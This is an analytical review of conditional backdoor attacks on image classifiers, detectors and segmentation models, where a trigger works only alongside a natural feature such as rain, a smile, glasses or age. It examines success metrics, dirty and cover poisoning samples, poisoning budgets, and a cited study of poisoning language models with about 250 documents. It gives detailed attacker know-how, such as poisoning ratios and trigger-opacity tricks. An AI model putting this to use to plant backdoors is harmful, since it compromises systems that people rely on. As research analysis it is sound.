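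Ordinary error also puts some pictures from other classes in the target class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measures this with a model trained on clean labels, which classified 0.1% of triggered truck pictures as "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dog pictures as "cat". A false activation rate of 5% would therefore be far above ordinary error for trucks but within it for dogs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) handles ordinary error by measuring success only on samples that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger is added.

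Ma and colleagues report only clean accuracy for models without a backdoor, so their false activation rates have no baseline for comparison. This probably matters little for faces. Their clean face model for the smile experiment misidentified 2.4% of pictures, and each error could name any of 199 wrong people, so few would name the attacker's target. The backdoored model put 3.9% of smiling faces without the trigger in the target class, so the backdoor probably caused most of those errors.

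### Pooled, average and worst-class success

The 92.6% in the worked example is a pooled rate, which treats all 270 effective samples as one group. Suppose they are spread unevenly over the nine classes:

| Classes | Effective samples in each | Successes in each | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| G | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| H | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| I | 10 | 2 | 20% |

If class $k$ has $n_k$ effective samples and success rate $s_k$, and $K$ classes have any effective samples at all, then

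$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_k n_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{class average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k, \qquad \text{worst class} = \min_k s_k .$$

The attack's pooled success rate is 92.6%, its class average is 82.8%, and its rate in the worst class is 20%. The pooled rate is high because classes A to F supply 240 of the 270 pictures. The pooled rate predicts how often the attack works on an effective picture chosen at random from the whole set, while the class average predicts how often it works when a class is chosen at random first and then a picture from that class. If the classes are employees and the attacker is employee I, neither figure is much use to the attacker, because the backdoor will usually fail for that employee.

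Differences of this size between classes are plausible. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) examines face recognition with triggers such as masks and fake beards. It finds that success varies from person to person and is higher when the trigger hides the parts of the face the model uses to recognise them. Success can also vary with the target class. *IU* (2026) describes an attack with 1,000 possible target classes, which succeeded more than 90% of the time for about 800 of them and less than half the time for fewer than 50.

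False activations can also be uneven across classes. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) uses a "class collateral damage rate" for backdoors meant to affect a single source class. The researchers put the trigger on 1,000 test images from another class and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. In many of their models, the backdoor badly affected some classes that the attacker had not chosen, apparently because those classes resembled the source class.

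In the worked example, the 14 trigger-only activations could be spread over all nine classes, or they could all come from class A. If they all came from class A, which has 60 non-effective samples, that class's rate would be 23%, ten times the pooled figure. An employee in class A would have trouble at the door about one in four times they wore the sunglasses, and might well report it.

### Stamping the trigger on random pictures

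Suppose a tester somehow knows the trigger but not the condition, and stamps the trigger on $n$ random pictures from outside the target class. Let $p$ be the share of these pictures that show the feature, $s$ the attack success rate and $t$ the trigger-only false activation rate. On average, $pn$ pictures show the feature, and the backdoor activates on $s \cdot pn$ of them. The other $(1-p)n$ pictures lack it, and the backdoor activates on $t \cdot (1-p)n$ of those. Dividing the total by $n$ gives the success rate that the tester sees:

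$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,t .$$

Ma and colleagues report $s = 98.9\%$ and $t = 1.1\%$ for traffic signs with rain as the feature, when the attacker only supplied data. If one picture in ten shows rain,

$$R = 0.1 \times 98.9\% + 0.9 \times 1.1\% \approx 10.9\% .$$

The tester measures a success rate of about 11%, although the trigger works almost every time in the rain. If 1% of the test pictures show rain, the measured rate falls to 2.1%, and if all of them come from dry days, it is 1.1%. The same formula predicts the success rate of an attacker who can add the trigger but cannot control the weather.

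An 11% success rate looks too low for a backdoor by the usual standard. Popovic and colleagues reason that a backdoored model by definition has a trigger with a high success rate, and they note that most attacks aim for more than 95%. Based on the traffic-sign numbers, the white square would reach 95% only if at least 96% of the test pictures showed rain.

Riaz and Yu argue more generally that a low success rate does not show that a model is clean. They planted ordinary backdoors, then weakened them by training the models further on correctly labeled pictures that contained the trigger. Their attacker keeps a copy of the model and tries pictures until one works, whereas a defender needs a pattern that shows up across many pictures. An HCB's low average comes from mixing pictures on which the trigger nearly always works with pictures on which it nearly always fails, and its attacker has the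 further advantage of knowing which are which.

Still, 11% is well above the 0.1% and 6.1% that *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* gives for a clean model. A tester who compared the result with a clean model's, instead of with a 95% threshold, might notice the difference. They could then look at the pictures that changed class. Of about 11 such pictures in 100, ten would show rain, which would reveal the condition. The main difficulty is that a real tester would not know the trigger.

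### How far the published measurements go

Ma and colleagues pool all classes when they report their four rates, so readers can't tell from the main results whether the backdoor works equally well for every class. The face test set is too small to measure success for each person, because it has 777 pictures of 200 people, or just under four each, and only some of those pictures show the feature.

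If half of each person's test images show a smile, each person has about two effective samples, and an individual success rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The pooled rate of 92.6% for smiles could mean that the attack occasionally fails for everyone, or that it always fails for about 15 of the 200 people and always works for the rest.

The worst-class rate would not help. Even if the true success rate were 92.6% for every person, the attack would fail on both pictures of a given person with probability $0.074^2$, or about 0.5%. Among 200 people, about one would therefore have a measured success rate of zero by chance. A useful comparison between people would need many more pictures of each.

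The other datasets have no such limit. The digit test set has 10,000 pictures in ten classes, and the traffic-sign test set has 12,630 in 43. Because the researchers added the rain with software, they could have made an effective sample from any sign. Attack success rates for each class would have been easy to compute and would have shown how evenly the backdoor works across classes.

Ma and colleagues' attack on the object detector succeeded on 87 of 100 pictures of people wearing the trigger T-shirt in the rain. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. The labels on the two false activation rates are swapped. The 5% listed for effective samples comes from pictures of the T-shirt without rain, which makes it the trigger-only rate by the paper's own definition. The 4% listed for non-effective samples comes from pictures with rain and other T-shirts.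 The paper gives no matching figure for a clean detector, so some of that 4% may be ordinary failures to detect a person in bad weather.

The traffic-sign experiment that combined the rain condition with a choice of source classes comes closest to separating classes. The researchers controlled the training and varied the number of source classes from 1 to 43, where 43 is the ordinary HCB. This required one more rate, the share of effective samples from non-source classes that the model puts in the target class when they carry the trigger. In the office example, this rate would cover smiling employees in sunglasses for whom the backdoor is not supposed to work.

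Accuracy on clean data did not fall, and all three false activation rates stayed low regardless of the number of source classes. The success rate was lowest with very few source classes, though still above 85%. It rose when there were slightly more, then levelled off. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower rate to training pictures from other classes that had both rain and the trigger but kept their correct labels. With few source classes, these pictures partly suppress the backdoor where it is supposed to work.

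*CASSOCK* (2022) reports that for source-specific backdoors without a natural feature, success and false activations both rose with the number of source classes, probably because the model increasingly learned to react to the trigger on any picture. The rain condition may explain why this did not happen in Ma and colleagues' experiments, because even with all 43 classes as sources, their training data still contained correctly labelled dry pictures with the trigger.

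Limiting the source classes also makes stamping the trigger on random pictures far less informative. If one of 43 equally sized classes is the source and one picture in ten shows rain, only about one picture in 430 meets both conditions. At a success rate of 85%, those pictures add 0.2 percentage points to the share of stamped pictures classified as the target class. If the false activation rates are around 1%, most of the pictures classified as the target class are false activations, and a tester who looked through them for a common feature would probably miss the rain.

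## How a model learns to require both trigger and feature

As with source-specific backdoors, poisoning only smiling faces does not teach the model that the sunglasses should work only on smiling faces. If an attacker adds the sunglasses only to photographs of smiling employees and labels the results "administrator", the sunglasses alone predict that label perfectly.

*Demon in the Variant* (2019), a study of source-specific backdoors, measures how readily models learn to rely on the trigger alone. The researchers added a box-shaped trigger to 200 pictures from a single class of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and relabelled them as the target class. These pictures made up 0.5% of the training set. A rule that required both that type of sign and the trigger would have fitted the data as well as a rule based on the trigger alone, but the model put 54.6% of triggered pictures from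 across all the classes in the target class. It did the same with 98.7% of random images that belonged to none of the classes when the researchers pasted the trigger on them.

The shortcut became stronger when the poisoned pictures came from more classes. With 2,000 poisoned pictures, the model assigned 67.1% of all triggered pictures to the target class when the poisoned ones came from one class, and 95.8% when they came from ten. The office example is closer to the ten-class case because smiling employees are spread over many classes, so poisoning only smiling faces would probably produce something close to an ordinary source-agnostic backdoor.

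### Closing both shortcuts

Ma and colleagues train the model to require both the trigger and the feature by using two kinds of poisoned image. Dirty samples contain both, and the attacker relabels them to the target class. Cover samples contain the trigger but not the feature, and they keep their correct labels.

Suppose the training set for the office door has 10,000 pictures. The attacker has poisoned 8% of them, half as dirty samples and half as cover samples, and 30% of the other 9,200 show a smile.

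| Pictures | Number | Smile | Sunglasses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, smiling | 2,760 | yes | no | correct name |
| Clean, not smiling | 6,440 | no | no | correct name |
| Dirty samples | 400 | yes | yes | administrator |
| Cover samples | 400 | no | yes | correct name |

If the model can already recognise everyone, it only has to learn when to answer "administrator" instead of the correct name. The next table shows how many training labels it would get wrong under each of four simple rules, excluding the few clean pictures of the administrator.

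| When the model answers "administrator" | Errors without cover samples | Errors with cover samples |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 400 | 400 |
| Whenever it detects the sunglasses | 0 | 400 |
| Whenever it detects a smile | 2,760 | 2,760 |
| Only when it detects both | 0 | 0 |

Without cover samples, a rule based on sunglasses alone fits the data as perfectly as one that requires both sunglasses and a smile, and it is easier to learn because the trigger looks much the same in every picture. The 400 cover samples rule out the sunglasses-only rule, and the 2,760 clean smiling faces rule out one based on smiles alone. The attacker usually doesn't need to add the clean smiling faces, because they are ordinary training pictures, but would have to if the feature were so rare that the training set contained hardly any clean examples.

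A large network can also fit the data by memorising the 400 cover samples one by one. It would then make no errors in training but still classify a new unsmiling employee in sunglasses as "administrator". The trigger-only false activation rate would reveal this, because it is measured on pictures outside the training set.

A simplified model with three numbers shows what the network has to learn. Let $t = 1$ if the picture has the sunglasses and $s = 1$ if it has a smile, with each being 0 otherwise. Suppose the sunglasses add $a$ to the administrator's score, a smile adds $b$, and the model answers "administrator" when

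$$a\,t + b\,s > c,$$

where $c$ is the lead that the correct person has at the start. The training pictures then impose three conditions:

$$a + b > c \ \ \text{(dirty)}, \qquad a < c \ \ \text{(cover)}, \qquad b < c \ \ \text{(clean, smiling)}.$$

The values $a = 2$, $b = 2$ and $c = 3$ satisfy all three conditions. Without cover samples, the condition $a < c$ disappears, and the network can also use $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, which ignores the smile. Real networks are far more complicated, but the conjunction is simple. Getting $b$ above zero is probably harder, because training for face recognition alone does little to preserve information about smiles.

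A small number of cover samples can greatly reduce the trigger's effect outside the source class. *Demon in the Variant* varied the number of cover samples while keeping 2% of the training set dirty, again with one source class. Without cover samples, similar numbers of dirty samples had made the model assign roughly 60% of all triggered pictures to the target class. Cover samples amounting to 0.1% of the data, or about 40 pictures, reduced the trigger's success rate outside the source class to 12.1%. Increasing them to 0.6% lowered the rate to 4.8%, and 1% brought almost no further reduction. The attack still worked on 96% to 98% of pictures from the source class throughout.

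### How many poisoned pictures it takes

Ma and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned traffic-sign data, using a white square as the trigger and rain as the feature. Their attacker supplied data but did not control training. The poisoning rate includes both dirty and cover samples, in equal numbers. The approximate counts below are based on GTSRB's 39,209 training pictures.

| Poisoning rate | Dirty samples | Cover samples | Attack success | Trigger-only false activation |
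|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 196 | 196 | 72.4% | 21.5% |
| 4% | 784 | 784 | up to 92% | below 5% |
| 12% | 2,353 | 2,353 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

At 1%, the model has learned the condition only partly. The square works more than three times as often in rainy pictures as in dry ones, but it still works in about one dry picture in five. At 4%, the feature-only false activation rate is also below 5%. Accuracy on clean pictures stays fairly stable at every rate.

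Rain seems to be a harder condition to learn than the class of a sign. The rain attack still had a trigger-only rate of 21.5% with about 200 cover samples, whereas the source-specific attack, which also used far more dirty samples, had a rate of 12.1% with about 40. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that the network can easily use the type of sign as a condition because identifying signs is its main task, whereas it would normally learn to ignore the weather.

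Both false activation rates fall sharply as the poisoning rate rises. The fall in the trigger-only rate is expected, because there are more cover samples. The fall in the feature-only rate is more surprising, because cover samples contain no rain and extra dirty samples might strengthen the link between rain and the target class. Perhaps a model with few examples loosely associates both the square and the rain with the target class, and needs more examples to learn that neither is enough alone.

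The ratio of dirty to cover samples has a different effect from their total number. Ma and colleagues fixed the poisoning rate at 8%, about 3,100 images, and changed the ratio from 90:10 to 10:90 in five steps. As the share of cover samples grew, attack success and trigger-only activation both fell, while clean accuracy and feature-only activation hardly changed.

*CASSOCK* reports the same pattern for source-specific backdoors on CIFAR-10. With cover data held at 10%, increasing the proportion of dirty data from 10% to 60% raised both the success rate and the false activation rate. Increasing the cover data while holding the dirty data at 10% lowered both. An attacker can therefore raise success and reduce false activations together by adding more dirty and cover data, whereas changing only the ratio improves one at the expense of the other.

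Ma and colleagues consider 50:50 the best ratio. That is a reasonable default, but they tested five ratios at one poisoning rate on one dataset, and the best choice also depends on the attacker's needs. An attacker who can try the office door several times might accept a lower success rate if it means coworkers accidentally activate the backdoor less often.

The same method works for object detectors, which find objects instead of choosing a class for the whole picture. To train the detector that misses people in a blue T-shirt when it rains, Ma and colleagues added 1,104 pictures to about 14,000 ordinary ones. Half were rainy pictures from which they had deleted the box around the person in the T-shirt, and half were dry pictures of people in the same T-shirt with the box left in place.

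### A fainter trigger during training

An attacker who can poison only a little data can make it more effective by varying the trigger's opacity, a method Ma and colleagues took from *CASSOCK*. The attacker puts a nearly transparent trigger on the dirty samples and a fully opaque one on the cover samples, then attacks with the opaque trigger after training.

The inequality from the office example shows why this helps. Let the faint trigger have strength $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1, and let the opaque one have strength 1. Training now requires

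$$a\tau + b > c \qquad \text{and} \qquad a < c .$$

In the attack, a picture with both the feature and the opaque trigger gets $a + b$, which exceeds $c$ by more than $a(1 - \tau)$, so the attack has a margin of safety on these pictures. On pictures without the feature, the trigger is no stronger than it was on the cover samples, from which the model learned to ignore it.

On traffic signs, the method cut false activations in *CASSOCK*'s source-specific attack from 15.1% to 2.3% and raised the success rate from 93.4% to 95.9%. In a face recognition test with sunglasses as the trigger, when the researchers kept false activations at zero, the attack succeeded 48.7% of the time with equally strong triggers and 86.1% with the faint and opaque pair.

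Ma and colleagues tested the method with the rain condition at a poisoning rate of 3%. The success rate rose from 85.6% to 93.7%, slightly above the 92% they achieved without the method at a poisoning rate of 4%. The trigger-only rate improved by only 0.1 percentage points.

The method also creates a new possible shortcut. All the dirty samples have a faint trigger and all the cover samples have an opaque one, so a model could fit the training data by responding only to faint triggers and ignoring the weather. That backdoor would fail in the attack because the attack uses the opaque trigger, so the 93.7% shows that the model mostly did not learn it. A likely reason is that a filter that detects a faint white square responds even more strongly to a bright one, which makes it hard to learn a rule that responds only to faint squares.

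Other kinds of trigger can also vary in strength. *CASSOCK* describes a trigger that distorts the whole image, weakly in dirty samples and strongly in cover samples. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time, with a false activation rate of 2.9%.

### When the attacker runs the training

A contractor who trains the model can also change the training loss. Ma and colleagues use one with three terms:

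$$J = \underbrace{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{bd}(x), y\big)}_{\text{clean term}} \;+\; \alpha \underbrace{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}^{ne}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{bd}(T(x)), y\big)}_{\text{cover term}} \;+\; \beta \underbrace{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}^{e}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{bd}(T(x)), y_t\big)}_{\text{dirty term}}$$

As before, $\mathcal{D}^{e}$ contains the pictures with the feature and $\mathcal{D}^{ne}$ those without it. The clean term rewards correct answers on pictures without the trigger, including rainy ones, which keeps clean accuracy high and feature-only activation low. The cover term rewards correct answers on dry pictures with the trigger, which keeps trigger-only activation low. The dirty term raises attack success by rewarding the target class on rainy pictures with the trigger.

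These are the same groups of pictures as in the office example, but the attacker can now set how much each group matters through the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ instead of through the number of poisoned pictures. Ma and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 0.3$ after a few trials and normally used $\beta = 0.2$. Raising $\beta$ made the attack succeed more often but also increased both false activation rates, because the model began to react to the square or the rain alone.

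The three loss terms conflict because they require different answers for very similar pictures. For a photograph of a stop sign in the rain, the clean term requires "stop sign", but the dirty term requires the target class once a small white square is added. For the same sign with the same square on a dry day, the cover term requires "stop sign" again. Making the model more sensitive to the square reduces the dirty term but tends to increase the cover term, and making it more sensitive to rain can likewise increase the clean term. All three terms can be small together only if the model has learned to respond to the combination of square and rain.

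Ma and colleagues found that training on all three terms from the start gave unstable results, so they split the training into two steps. They first trained the model on only the clean and cover terms, after which it classified signs accurately and ignored the square on dry pictures. They then added the dirty term and trained the model further.

On traffic signs, the two procedures produced similar clean accuracy. The one-step attack succeeded on 68.1% of rainy pictures with the trigger, and the two-step attack on 99.2%. Both false activation rates were several times higher with the one-step attack. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the conflict between the terms, though some of it may come from the extra training in the second step.

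The conflict between clean, cover and dirty pictures cannot fully explain why the one-step attack did so much worse. Ordinary training has to reconcile the same three kinds of picture, yet an attacker who only added poisoned pictures, with no special loss or separate steps, reached 98.9% on the same task at a poisoning rate of 12%. The one-step attack's difficulty may therefore come more from its particular combination of loss terms and weights than from learning to require both trigger and feature.

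For traffic signs, control over training improves only slightly on 12% poisoning. Success goes from 98.9% to 99.2%, and the two false activation rates fall by about half, to 1.3% and 0.6%. The improvement is much larger for smiles, where the trigger-only rate falls from 9.6% to 0.4%.

Network size also matters. The traffic-sign results come from ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer network. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a six-layer network, attack success fell from 99.2% to 92.8%, trigger-only activation rose from 0.6% to 4.2%, and feature-only activation fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The smaller network apparently learned less about rain and relied more on the square. *CASSOCK* similarly reports slightly higher success and fewer false activations with a larger network, so the trend towards larger models probably helps this kind of attack.

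### How realistic the poisoning rates are

Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker who only supplies data prefers a low poisoning rate, but their main experiments for that attacker use rates of 12% for traffic signs and 15% for digits and faces. They tested lower rates only for traffic signs, so it is unclear how well the attack works on faces at 4%. Even at 15%, the backdoor tied to smiles had a trigger-only rate of 9.6%, and less poisoning would probably raise it.

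High poisoning rates are common in backdoor research. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared attack papers with a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Among survey participants, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% said that outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model, as a backdoor attack requires.

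Outsiders may still be able to alter the data at its source, for instance on a public website. The survey participants tended to take either none or a large part of their training data from public sources, and shares of 10% to 30% were the least common. If a company takes half its pictures from the web, a single attacker could in principle poison 12% of all its pictures, but would have to control about a quarter of the web pictures to do so.

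*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of an image dataset an attacker could control by buying expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Older face datasets were more exposed, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.17% of VGG Face, 0.32% of PubFig and 0.61% of FaceScrub. All of these shares are below the 1% at which the rain backdoor worked poorly.

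An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the labels, but can still create dirty samples by swapping a photograph hosted there and labelled with the target person's name for one of someone else, smiling and wearing the trigger. Carlini and colleagues tested a similar substitution on a local copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) and leaving the captions unchanged. The trained model misclassified their chosen image 60% of the time. However, that attack had to change the model's output for only one particular image, which is much easier than teaching it a general rule.

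For a conditional backdoor, the substitution would leave the attacker with mostly cover samples, and such a ratio lowered attack success in Ma and colleagues' tests. Cover samples would be easy to make, because the attacker could add the trigger to unsmiling photographs of almost anyone on the domains they had bought. Dirty samples would need photographs that already carry the target person's name, and few of those may be for sale.

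In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that planting a backdoor in a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than on their share of the data as all these comparisons assume. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, with no further condition.

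The same could be true of a conditional backdoor in an image classifier. Clean pictures never contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no new evidence about what to do when the trigger is present. If the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share of the dataset, the 1,568 that worked for traffic signs at 4% might also work in a dataset as large as VGG Face, where they would make up 0.06% and fall well within the $1,000 budget. This is speculative because Ma and colleagues changed the poisoning rate on a dataset of fixed size, so the number and the share always rose together and their effects can't be separated.

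More recent work on text suggests that outsiders who own no websites can poison a small share of training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13% of all documents. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

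By current estimates, an anonymous attacker on the web could therefore poison far less than 12% or 15% of a dataset. A contractor or crowd worker who supplies pictures for a small, specialised dataset could more plausibly reach those rates. In the face experiments, 15% of the training set was only about 790 pictures, or four for each of the 200 people. If 50 workers each supplied an equal share of a dataset, one of them could poison 2% of it, and six would have to work together to reach 12%.

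None of these limits apply to an attacker who trains the model. Judging by Grosse and colleagues' survey, this route is also open more often in practice, since 48.1% of participants said they take models from third parties and train them further on their own data.

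## Which natural features can serve as the condition

An attacker who can poison the data or run the training still has to choose the feature. Ma and colleagues define it as one that is irrelevant to the model's task and appears in some samples of many classes. Their experiments suggest that the model must also be able to learn the feature, and that the attacker must be able to obtain it both for the training pictures and later when using the backdoor.

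### Frequency and supply

A more common feature makes the backdoor easier to notice because the trigger works on more randomly chosen pictures. Suppose half the faces in a test set smile and one in 15 wears glasses. Based on Ma and colleagues' results for poisoned data, the trigger would work on about 51% of random faces if the backdoor required a smile, and on about 12% if it required glasses.

A rare feature is harder to collect. In the face experiments, half of the roughly 790 poisoned pictures were dirty samples, so the attacker needed about 395 pictures with the feature, or one for every 13 in the training set. It is easy to find that many smiling faces, but harder to find that many faces with glasses. Ma and colleagues suggest searching an existing dataset with a program that detects the feature, collecting pictures by hand, or adding the feature with image-generating software. They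 chose CelebA mainly because its pictures are already labeled for attributes such as smiles and glasses.

The attacker also needs the feature to be present during the attack, which is easy to arrange for a smile, glasses or paper, but not for rain or a patient's age.

An attacker who uses a natural feature rarely has to supply examples of the feature alone, because ordinary training data usually contain them already. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack on a model that controls a robot. The attack requires two triggers, an altered starting pose and a faint pattern in the camera image. Ordinary training data contain neither, so the attacker has to supply examples of each one alone. In a poisoned recording, about 58% of frames have both triggers and a wrong action. Another 21% have only the pose and 21% have only part of the image pattern, and these frames keep the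 correct action.

### Five features on three datasets

Ma and colleagues' main experiments cover five features and use a white square as the trigger. In the table, "data" means the attacker only supplied poisoned pictures, and "training" means the attacker also controlled the training. The accuracy of a model without a backdoor is in brackets.

| Dataset and feature | Attacker controls | Clean data accuracy | Attack success | Feature-only false activation | Trigger-only false activation |
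|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black paper | Data | 98.7% (99.1%) | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| | Training | 99.3% (99.1%) | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, rain | Data | 97.5% (98.2%) | 98.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| | Training | 97.9% (98.2%) | 99.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| CelebA, smile | Data | 95.4% (97.6%) | 92.6% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| | Training | 96.2% (97.6%) | 99.2% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth | Data | 96.1% (96.5%) | 93.8% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
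| | Training | 96.4% (96.5%) | 98.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| CelebA, glasses | Data | 95.9% (96.7%) | 98.4% | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| | Training | 97.3% (96.7%) | 97.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

The two features with the best results are also the most artificial, whereas the smiles, open mouths and glasses are real. The digit model may have reacted to any white square visible against the paper. The simulated rain was added to traffic-sign pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Editing software draws rain in a limited number of ways, and the network may have learned the look of those streaks, so the 98.9% result is weak evidence of how the backdoor would behave in real rain.

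### Why glasses beat smiles

With poisoned data, the backdoor succeeded on 98.4% of faces with glasses and 92.6% of smiling faces. Ma and colleagues conjecture that glasses are easier to learn because they sit in the middle of the face, the region that matters most for recognition. They cite as partial support the trigger-only rate, which is lower for glasses than for smiles or open mouths. The lower rate suggests that the model learned glasses better, but it doesn't show that position is the reason. Comparing glasses with a hat or earrings would test whether position matters.

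The feature-only rates also suggest that the model learned glasses well, perhaps too well. It put 7.5% of faces with glasses but no trigger in the target class, about twice the rate for smiles. In the condition $a + b > c$ from the office example, glasses seem to have a large $b$, whereas the smile model relies more on $a$, the strength of the trigger.

The 7.5% may also be due to a shortage of pictures with glasses. If the attacker turns most of them into dirty samples, few clean ones are left to teach the model that glasses alone do not indicate the target class.

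Face recognition networks also hold a good deal of information about glasses before anyone attacks them. In *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict 113 attributes from the lists of numbers that two standard networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, compute for each face. On people it had not seen, the classifier predicted 39 attributes with a balanced accuracy above 90%, including glasses, make-up, hairstyle and age. It reached 90% on another 35 when the researchers counted only the more confident half of its predictions.

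An attacker who picks such a feature may only have to connect it to the trigger, without teaching the network to see it.

Part of the gap between glasses and smiles could be chance. Ma and colleagues do not say how many of their 777 test faces show each feature, so the 98.4% success rate for glasses could mean one failure in 62 pictures. If the true rate for glasses were 92.6%, the same as for smiles, a sample of 62 would still contain at most one failure about 5% of the time. The smaller gap between smiles and open mouths could easily be noise.

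The order reverses when the attacker controls the training, with 99.2% success for smiles, 98.4% for open mouths and 97.9% for glasses. Ma and colleagues write that control over training improved all four measures, but the success rate for glasses fell by half a percentage point. In a small sample, that is less than one picture, so it hardly matters. The increase for smiles is more informative because it shows that the network can learn smiles about as well as glasses if the training emphasizes them enough.

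### A feature that is hard to see

Age was the most difficult feature Ma and colleagues tried. Their skin-lesion test used a 101-layer network and the 25,331 pictures in the ISIC 2019 collection, and the backdoor was meant to work only if the patient was under 55. Although the attacker controlled the training, the backdoor worked on only 75.9% of younger patients' pictures with the trigger, and it also worked on 16.3% of older patients' pictures.

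The network then received a second output, called a head. One head gives the diagnosis and the other predicts the age group, and both share the layers that analyse the picture. Training the age head makes the shared layers retain information about age, which the backdoor can use.

| | Clean data accuracy | Attack success | Feature-only false activation | Trigger-only false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
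| Diagnosis head only | 91.3% | 75.9% | 3.8% | 16.3% |
| With an age head | 91.6% | 90.8% | 4.1% | 7.6% |

The second head roughly halved the trigger-only rate and hardly changed the other errors. With it, the age backdoor was still only about as good as the smile backdoor planted by an attacker who supplied only data. Such an attacker cannot add a head to the victim's network, so age would probably be a poor condition for them.

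The age cut-off of 55 may cause some of the errors. Skin ages gradually, so lesions from patients aged 54 and 56 can look alike, yet the model is trained to give different answers for them. If this is the main problem, the errors should be concentrated among patients close to 55. Ma and colleagues report no results by age that would show this.

How hard a feature is to learn also depends on the kind of picture. Terhörst and colleagues could easily predict age from faces, but a close-up of a mole contains far fewer clues about a person's age.

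Fairness research has produced similar backdoors, in which the condition is a person's demographic group. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, attacked models that process both images and text. When the trigger is present, the model gives wrong answers for the targeted group and correct ones for everyone else. The datasets included HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion pictures that Ma and colleagues cite as a source of ISIC 2019.

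Luo and Shu argue that changing labels alone does not reliably separate the two groups inside the model. They therefore added loss terms that keep the trigger from changing the internal representations of other people's pictures, but make it push those of the targeted group's pictures away from their usual place. On the skin lesions, the accuracy gap between the groups was below 1.5 percentage points without the trigger and more than 27 points with it. The larger gap persisted through two rounds of further training by the victim. As with the age head, the attacker made a difficult condition work by shaping the network's internal representations, which requires control over the training.

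*BadFair* (2024) applies group-dependent triggers to text. It reports that ordinary poisoning, which ignores the group, produces models that treat all groups alike.

The size of the network matters too. The rain backdoor worked less well in the six-layer network than in ResNet18, but the six-layer network was also less accurate on clean signs (95.4% against 97.9%). An attacker who supplies data doesn't know which network the victim will use, so the best choice is a feature that even a small network can learn.

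### Red cars in street scenes

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole picture. A self-driving car can use this to tell the road from obstacles. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, describe a conditional attack meant to make such a model label a car as road only if the car is red and carries the trigger. They chose red because their dataset contained enough red cars.

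This feature divides a single class, so the attack is closest to the HCB variant that requires the trigger, rain and a particular class of traffic sign together.

The attacker supplies data but does not know the victim's model, so Zhang and colleagues first train a substitute model on similar pictures and use it to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity. For an attack that gets cars classified as road, this method produced one faint circle at the centre of the car, an eighth of the car's width. They also use the substitute model to find classes with similar internal representations, which are easier to swap. Cars and roads were the second most similar pair, after buildings and vegetation.

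On BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, the model labelled 92.0% of the attacked car pixels as road when the attacker poisoned 20% of the training pictures. With 5% poisoned, it labelled 86.2% as road. A version that made the model label cars as people reached 99.2%. The backdoored model segmented clean pictures about as well as a model without a backdoor. The attack also worked on three transformer models, with success rates of 90% to 92%.

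These results don't show that the colour matters, because Zhang and colleagues report no success rate for cars of other colours that carry the trigger. A model that responded to the circle alone would score just as well, and the same attack without any condition reached 94.3%. They illustrate the condition with example pictures but don't describe any cover samples, such as correctly labelled blue cars with the trigger.

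They also report that the attack still reached 89.7% when only 1% of the poisoned pictures met the condition. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what the other 99% contained and how they were labelled.

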